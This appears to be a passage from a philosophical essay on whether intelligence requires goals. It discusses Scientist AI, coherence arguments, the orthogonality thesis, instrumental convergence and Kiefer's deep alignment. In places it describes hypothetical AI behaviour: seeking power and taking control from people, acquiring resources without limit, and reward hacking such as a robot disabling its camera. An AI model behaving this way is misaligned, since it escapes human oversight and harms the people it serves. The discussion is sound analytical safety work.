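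Branwen's point about choosing computations is the best argument for a ceiling on what an AI without goals can do. A system that couldn't direct its own reasoning would surely do badly on long proofs, because there are too many possible steps to try them all. But the Scientist AI has a generator to direct its reasoning, so the argument applies only to systems that lack even the aim of answering the question. Mathematics gives little reason to think a mind also needs goals about the outside world. A proof's correctness doesn't depend on its effect on anyone, so developers could apparently reward a generator for finding proofs without giving it any goals about what happens afterward.

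There is also little evidence against a ceiling on what an AI without goals can do. Bengio thinks a Scientist AI might be more capable than current models, because its training would force it to reason in steps people can check. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would presumably be investing in the idea if it were true. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics and that companies were too busy competing to try a different approach. Neither argument rests on a measurement. Critics also say that the project may arrive too late to matter, and at the time of the interview LawZero had raised only about $35 million from philanthropists. These are competitive disadvantages, but they don't show that a system without goals can't understand as much as an agent.

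LawZero plans two kinds of experiment, but only the second could reveal a limit on how capable an AI can become without goals. The first would retrain an existing top model to answer like a Scientist AI. This could show that the model became more honest without losing ability, but it would have acquired part of that ability through goal-directed training, so its success wouldn't show that anyone could reach the same level without goals. The second would train a model from scratch. This would be a fairer test, especially if researchers gave an ordinary model the same data and computing power and compared the two as both grew. For now LawZero can afford to do this only with small models, of perhaps fewer than 10 billion parameters, and a limit might appear only at levels of ability well beyond what models of that size can reach.

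## What the claim implies about an AI's goals

If engineers found that no system could get past a certain level of understanding without goals, every very capable AI would have goals, but we would still know very little about what they were. The claim that acting on knowledge is part of intelligence doesn't by itself show that an AI's goals would be lasting and ambitious, or that a truly intelligent AI would want good things, though people who think intelligence involves goals often assume one or the other.

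### Goals for a task and standing goals

A *task goal* is a goal a system has only until it finishes or gives up a particular task. The Courier has one while delivering a parcel. A *standing goal* lasts from one task to the next, like the setting on a thermostat.

Whether a goal lasts is separate from whose goal it is and how much of the world it concerns. A thermostat's goal is lasting but narrow, and it comes from the owner. A woman who wants to finish a crossword before lunch has a goal of her own, but it is short-lived. If a company told an AI to increase company profits every year in every country, the goal would be lasting and far-reaching but not the AI's own.

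Under the weak form of the constitutive claim, task goals are enough for intelligence. The middle form requires a little more, but a chess program satisfies it. The program tries to win every game it plays, but it does nothing in one game to improve its chances in the next, and it does nothing between games. So a goal can stay the same for years without the system ever planning more than an hour ahead. Only the strong form requires the goals to be the system's own, and even these can be modest, since a bacterium has goals of its own but no long-term plans.

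The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah noticed how easily people skip these distinctions. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, he writes that the writers on AI risk he had read consistently assumed that a superintelligent agent would maximise something over the long-term future. They often left this assumption unstated, which made it hard to question.

### What consistency proves

One argument for the assumption is based on consistency. Suppose an agent would pay a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for cocoa, and a third to swap cocoa for tea. Anyone could take all its money by repeating these trades. *Coherence arguments* generalise from cases like this to the claim that an agent can avoid such losses only if it acts as though it gave every outcome a number, called a utility, and chose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of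 the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. A superintelligent agent would presumably avoid any loss that we could spot. According to the argument, it would therefore maximise expected utility, and so it would have goals.

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, rejects the last step. Take any rule for choosing actions, however silly, and define a utility function as follows:

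U(h, a) = 1 if the rule picks action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

Here h is everything that has happened so far. A robot that only twitches earns one point per step, or 100 points in 100 steps. If it stopped for one step to pull a child out of a pond, it would earn 99. By this measure the twitching robot maximises expected utility, and so does an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with "A".

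The construction works because utility depends on the whole history, including the agent's own actions. Even the agent that trades in circles might have a utility function that favours histories with exactly those trades. Coherence would rule out more behaviour if utility could depend only on the state of the world at a given moment, but Shah sees no reason to assume an AI's preferences would be limited in this way.

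Shah adds that the twitching robot could be intelligent, because some part of it might predict the future very accurately and know how to bring about different outcomes, even if that part had no influence on the twitching. This is the same case as the Atlas with a tic, so anyone who accepts the constitutive claim will deny that the robot is intelligent. Shah expects this reply, and says that if intelligence includes having goals by definition, his point becomes that we may not want to build superintelligent AI, since we could build other things that are as useful and less risky.

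Shah's argument doesn't refute the claim that acting on knowledge is part of what intelligence is. But it does mean that we can't infer an intelligent AI's goals from its coherence, because every possible pattern of behaviour is coherent under some utility function.

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) disagrees with Shah and argues that these arguments still imply a pressure toward having goals. Training is one plausible source of this pressure. When developers reward a system for outcomes, training tends to remove twitching and circular trades because they waste time. Shah accepts that nobody would build the twitching robot on purpose. But this pressure comes from what developers choose to reward, so training on hour-long tasks favours systems that get results within an hour. Such a system might behave the same way on longer projects, but we would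 need experiments to find out.

Shah suggests a more useful test for goals in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. A system has a goal if we can predict what it will do in new circumstances by asking what would best achieve that goal. Suppose two programs play noughts and crosses perfectly. One works out its moves from the rules, and the other looks them up in a table. If we reverse the rules so that whoever gets three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly, but the second loses to any attentive opponent. Only the first was trying to win in a sense that helps us predict its behavior, and its goal didn't extend beyond the game.

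### Any goal or only good ones

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that intelligence mostly doesn't restrict what an AI could want. According to his *orthogonality thesis*, almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a superintelligence could spend its existence counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or calculating ever more digits of pi. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and an agent can use this skill to pursue any end.

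The constitutive claim doesn't conflict with this. An intelligent system might need to have some goal even though nearly any goal would do, just as a car has to be some colour but can be any colour. The claim rules out only a superintelligence with no goals.

Even if an intelligent system acts on what it knows, and a very intelligent one knows what is good, it may not do good, because knowledge can guide action toward any end. A torturer, for example, acts on the knowledge that pain is terrible, and would be less effective with less knowledge. To conclude that a system that knows what is good will do it, we would need the further premise that moral knowledge itself motivates action, as Wang Yangming thought.

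David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, moral knowledge alone can't give an AI good goals. But Bostrom says his thesis doesn't depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs can motivate action on their own, he argues, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. Or it might plan brilliantly but never acquire those beliefs, because it lacks an ability needed to fully grasp moral facts.

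Intelligence in Bostrom's sense is very close to what Aristotle calls cleverness, whereas Aristotle's practical wisdom also requires good ends. Aristotle therefore denies orthogonality for practical wisdom, the highest form of practical intelligence, but accepts something like it for cleverness. Bostrom can agree with him on both points, because he deliberately leaves richer ideas of rationality out of his thesis. He illustrates this with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit. The character cares about his future pain in the ordinary way unless it will come on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, and says only that such a person could still be extremely good at planning, and so very intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

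If Aristotle is right, an AI that pursued bad ends would not be wise, but it could still be clever enough to outwit wise people.

The thesis also has exceptions, since a very simple system couldn't hold very complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is about what is possible. Bostrom notes that it leaves open how hard it would be to give a superintelligence any particular goal. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, that highly intelligent agents with more or less any final goals can exist. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that the word "orthogonal" invites a stronger reading, that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated among the AI systems people will actually build. Possibility alone doesn't establish this stronger claim, which would give us little reason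 to expect an AI to want what we want. A printer could produce a book with its words in any order, but nearly every book in a library makes sense because somebody chose the order.

### Intelligence as getting what every goal needs

Jessica Taylor, who has written several critiques of orthogonality, starts from the problem of measuring intelligence without favouring one goal. An AI that is trying to make paperclips isn't stupid because it makes few staples. But an AI that wanted staples and one that wanted paperclips would both benefit from getting energy first. Something that helps with almost any final goal is a *convergent instrumental goal*. Taylor therefore proposes, as a rough definition, that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals. Because the agent only has to tend to achieve them, one that chooses well but has bad luck can still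 count as intelligent.

The definition avoids the mistake of judging the chess master by whether he beats the child, but it misjudges some other agents. Jessica Taylor accepts that an agent whose goal was to die as quickly as possible would count as unintelligent, because it would never gather anything useful. Yet such an agent might have to outwit hospital staff trying to keep it alive, and if it succeeded, most of us would call it clever. The definition also suits long projects better than single tasks, since someone who answers one hard mathematical question may need no resources beyond a few minutes' thought.

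Shah, by contrast, expects an agent with long-term goals to gather power and resources, but he regards this as a consequence of such goals, not as what defines them. He also thinks an intelligent agent that didn't accumulate power could exist. His approach seems better, because if the definition of intelligence includes gathering resources, we can't discover whether intelligent systems do it.

Jessica Taylor's doubts about orthogonality don't depend on her definition. She asks whether we can change an agent's goals without changing its intelligence, and uses an example with three states: start, left and right. From start, the agent can move left or right, and then it stays there. The agent gives each state a value and always moves toward the state with the highest value.

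We can choose any values for left and right, and they determine the value of start. If left is 3 and right is 5, start must be 5, because the best the agent can do from there is to go right. If we lower right to 1, start must fall to 3.

To see what happens if we ignore this, suppose that before reaching start, the agent has to choose between start and a cellar worth 4, where it would have to stay. With the original values, it goes to start and then right, and ends up with 5. If we changed only the value of start, to 2, the agent would choose the cellar. It would still value right above everything else, so its goal would be the same, but it would be worse at reaching it.

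In an example this small, we can see which numbers represent the agent's goals and which represent its knowledge of how to achieve them, but we can't do this in a mouse's brain. Evolution and experience may have given the mouse something like a value for each situation, without a separate list of what it ultimately wants. Changing one of those values could make the mouse less competent as easily as it could change what the mouse pursues.

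Even when goals are easy to separate, some may go with more intelligence than others. By Jessica Taylor's definition, a very impatient agent would be less intelligent than a patient one because it would neglect to build up energy or tools. She also looks for goals that would make an agent unusually intelligent. In one example, agents believe in Newton's physics and want to arrange matter in particular ways. A few want arrangements that, unknown to them, are working quantum computers, so they would end up with far more powerful machines than the others. She admits that this case is strange because it depends on the agents being permanently wrong about physics. In a less contrived case, an agent likes to build varied and interesting things, which makes it more likely to stumble on something useful.

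In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor takes a position between a strong version of orthogonality and "diagonality". The strong version of orthogonality holds that pursuing a strange goal adds no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve it. Diagonality holds that final goals converge as intelligence increases. Taylor rejects diagonality because even the standard theories of ideal reasoning don't determine an agent's utility function. She thinks minds don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay fixed.

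Even if a mind's goals and abilities are hard to change separately, that mind can still be possible, so the difficulty is compatible with Bostrom's thesis. It matters more to developers, who might alter an AI's abilities when they meant to alter only its goals, or the reverse. The constitutive claim doesn't tell us how often this would happen, because knowledge guides action both in the Courier, which stores its map and address separately, and in a mouse, which may have the two thoroughly mixed.

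### What an imposed end requires

By Jessica Taylor's definition, an AI must tend to acquire resources to count as intelligent. Bostrom gives an argument for the same tendency. An agent is usually more likely to achieve its goal if it continues to exist and keeps that goal. Better reasoning, better technology and more resources usually help too. He concludes that many intelligent agents would pursue these things, whatever their final goals. If some of them foresaw that people might get in the way, they would have a reason to take control from people.

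Omohundro made an early version of this argument. His stated starting point, in the passage that Shah quotes, is that calling a system an artificial intelligence means that "it has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world". This is the middle form of the constitutive claim, or very close to it. But the argument requires only that an AI have goals. An AI that had goals for another reason, such as its makers wanting a useful assistant, would have the same reasons to seek resources even if the constitutive claim were false.

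Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, asks what kind of thing these instrumental goals are. He starts from Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts. An oak grows because of what it is. A wooden bed can burn or rot because it is wood, but its purpose as a place to sleep comes from people, not from the wood. Fourie regards AI systems as very complicated artefacts, whose ends come from the people who design, train and use them.

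He then applies Aristotle's idea of *hypothetical necessity*, meaning what must be the case if a certain end is to be achieved. Bricks and beams, for example, are necessary only if there is going to be a house. An AI's instrumental goals can arise in the same way. If developers reward a system for long-range planning and then use it where resources are scarce, it may have to acquire resources to do its job, even though nobody told it to.

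The developers who train a system, the company that runs it and the person who uses it can also impose different ends on it. Fourie argues that these ends can combine to require behaviour that none of them would require alone.

Other instrumental behaviour may arise by accident. Aristotle describes a man who happens to meet someone who owes him money when he goes to the market for another reason. Both had reasons for being there, but neither had planned the meeting. Similarly, a quirk of an AI system's training data, an unusual request and a fault in the network might together produce something that looks like a plan to gain power.

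Fourie concludes that some pursuit of instrumental goals is part of being a complex, goal-directed artefact rather than a bug, so governments and developers should manage these goals instead of hoping to eliminate them. They could do this by choosing a system's ends and surroundings carefully, limiting the actions it can take, and, in the short term, making it plan less far ahead.

As an example of the last suggestion, suppose two Couriers have equally good maps and use them equally well. Each could spend three hours getting a second battery, which would save five minutes on every later delivery. After 36 deliveries, the battery would have saved as much time as it took to get. A Courier that plans for the next ten deliveries has no reason to get it, while one that plans for the next thousand has a strong reason.

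But this also weakens Fourie's claim that we can't eliminate instrumental goals. A means is necessary only for a particular end, so changing the end or shortening the plan may remove the need for it. An ambitious, long-range goal will always require some means, but we can choose not to give an AI such a goal, and some designs go further by giving the AI no goals at all. Accidental behaviour is harder to remove this way, because nobody can foresee every combination of circumstances.

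Hypothetical necessity also supports only part of Bostrom's argument. It explains why an AI would acquire the resources its goal requires, just as a builder needs bricks for a house, but Bostrom worries about an AI that never stops acquiring them. He argues that even a small goal could lead to this. Suppose an AI has to make exactly 32 paperclips. It makes them and is 99% sure that they all meet the specification. If each round of checks and repairs cuts its remaining doubt by 90%, the first round raises its chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. The gain keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. If checking has no drawback for the AI and it has nothing better to do, it will keep checking forever and keep acquiring more resources to check with.

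The AI doesn't need these resources in Aristotle's sense, since it already has its 32 paperclips. It keeps checking because it is maximising a probability and its goal gives it no reason to stop. If each round of checks carried a penalty equal to the value of a tenth of a percentage point of probability, it would do one round and finish. So a task goal isn't automatically safe, but the danger here comes from combining it with unlimited maximisation and no penalty for further checks, and the constitutive claim requires neither.

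Bostrom himself says that how useful these things are depends on the agent's situation. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own. He also gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a good rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its own brain.

An AI is likely to seek power when it has long-range goals, can acquire resources easily, and faces few limits on what it may do. Companies may well build such systems because they would be profitable. If so, the risk is serious whether or not acting on knowledge is part of intelligence.

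### Whether only living things have ends

Fourie's comparison with a bed suggests that an AI's goals are never really its own. In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) goes further and denies that today's AI systems care about anything. He calls an AI *deeply* aligned with us if its motives have the right structure, so that we can be confident it actually values something and doesn't just seem to share our values.

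Kiefer begins by contrasting knowledge with desire. Knowledge is easy to come by, because almost any physical trace can store information for something able to read it, whereas desire has to produce movement from within. He thinks living things do this by maximising entropy within limits, which roughly means keeping as many possibilities open as they can while staying the kind of thing they are.

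One of the formulas he discusses, called *empowerment*, measures how much control an agent has over where it ends up:

I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the entropy of the agent's future states, and H(S | A) is the entropy that remains once we know its actions. Suppose a mouse can leave a room by any of four holes, chooses each equally often, and always reaches the one it chose. H(S) is 2 bits and H(S | A) is 0, so the mouse's empowerment is 2 bits. A leaf that the wind blows to one of four corners at random also has an H(S) of 2 bits, but nothing the leaf does affects where it lands, so H(S | A) is also 2 bits and its empowerment is 0.

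A programmer could put this formula into a digital agent, but Kiefer thinks that would leave out what matters. He argues that in a living body, random physical fluctuations are part of how the animal thinks and chooses. A digital computer has to suppress such fluctuations so that every 0 stays a 0. The same program can then run on any number of machines and survive the destruction of any one of them. Living things depend on *mortal computation*, in which the thinking can't be separated from the body that does it and ends when that body dies. Kiefer compares a computer to a sign with letters made of flames. The message is in the shape of the letters, which makes no difference to the fire, whereas an ordinary fire grows by itself once lit.

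Like Hans Jonas, Kiefer ties real ends to life. But Jonas emphasised an organism's need to keep itself going, while Kiefer thinks life's deepest tendency is toward change, even when that change destroys a particular living thing. He uses "life" so broadly that it includes fire.

Kiefer thinks his account explains *reward hacking*, in which an AI gets its reward in a way its designers didn't intend. In one standard example, a cleaning robot is rewarded whenever its camera detects no mess, so it switches the camera off. People do something similar when they take drugs for pleasure, but a person can have reasons to give up drugs and can even try to change what they want. Kiefer argues that an agent governed only by reward has no possible reason to do anything but pursue reward. It could rewrite its own goals, but it would use its existing goals to decide whether to do so.

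That last difference is smaller than it looks. Kiefer concedes that people may only ever change their desires because of a desire they already have. A woman who takes up meditation to become calmer, for example, already wants to be calm. He replies that living things also explore in ways that no fixed goal explains. This may be true, but he doesn't test whether adding physical noise to a computer would make it less prone to reward hacking. The robot is also an odd example of a system without motivation, since it found and used an unexpected way to get what its training had rewarded.

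*Functionalists* can press this point, because they hold that what makes something a goal is the part it plays in producing behaviour, not what it is made of. Bostrom thinks an AI might pursue a goal with great intelligence even if nothing in it corresponded to a human belief or desire. Fourie agrees with Kiefer that an AI's ends are not its own, but his theory supports the functionalists here because hypothetical necessity works the same way for natural and imposed ends. If reaching the station requires a charged battery, the Courier needs one whether the wish to get there is its own or a customer's.

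Kiefer could accept all this about behaviour and still warn us not to rely on it. He thinks a system that only appears to have motives might behave well for a long time and then act unpredictably in a new situation. This is a reasonable worry, but it isn't clear that being alive would prevent the problem. The program that played noughts and crosses by the rules was an ordinary digital program, and its goal still predicted its behaviour when the rules changed. People often surprise us even though they are alive. Kiefer also accepts that, by his account, plankton are deeply aligned with human beings. He doesn't think this refutes him, but it shows that deep alignment is far from enough to make two agents want the same things.

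He also finds some reassurance in his theory. If sophisticated agency requires mortal hardware, digital systems, whose great advantage is copying knowledge easily, are unlikely to become cunning agents with schemes of their own. The functionalist reply is strongest against this conclusion. A digital system that effectively pursued an imposed goal could seriously endanger people even if it cared about nothing.

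Kiefer's argument bears more directly on what would be lost if machines replaced us. He argues that if the machines couldn't feel or value anything, their success would be an unmitigated disaster for life, even though some people would accept our replacement as the next stage in the evolution of minds. A functionalist who thinks the right organisation is enough for feeling would dispute his view of the machines, but showing how well the machines achieve their goals wouldn't settle the matter.
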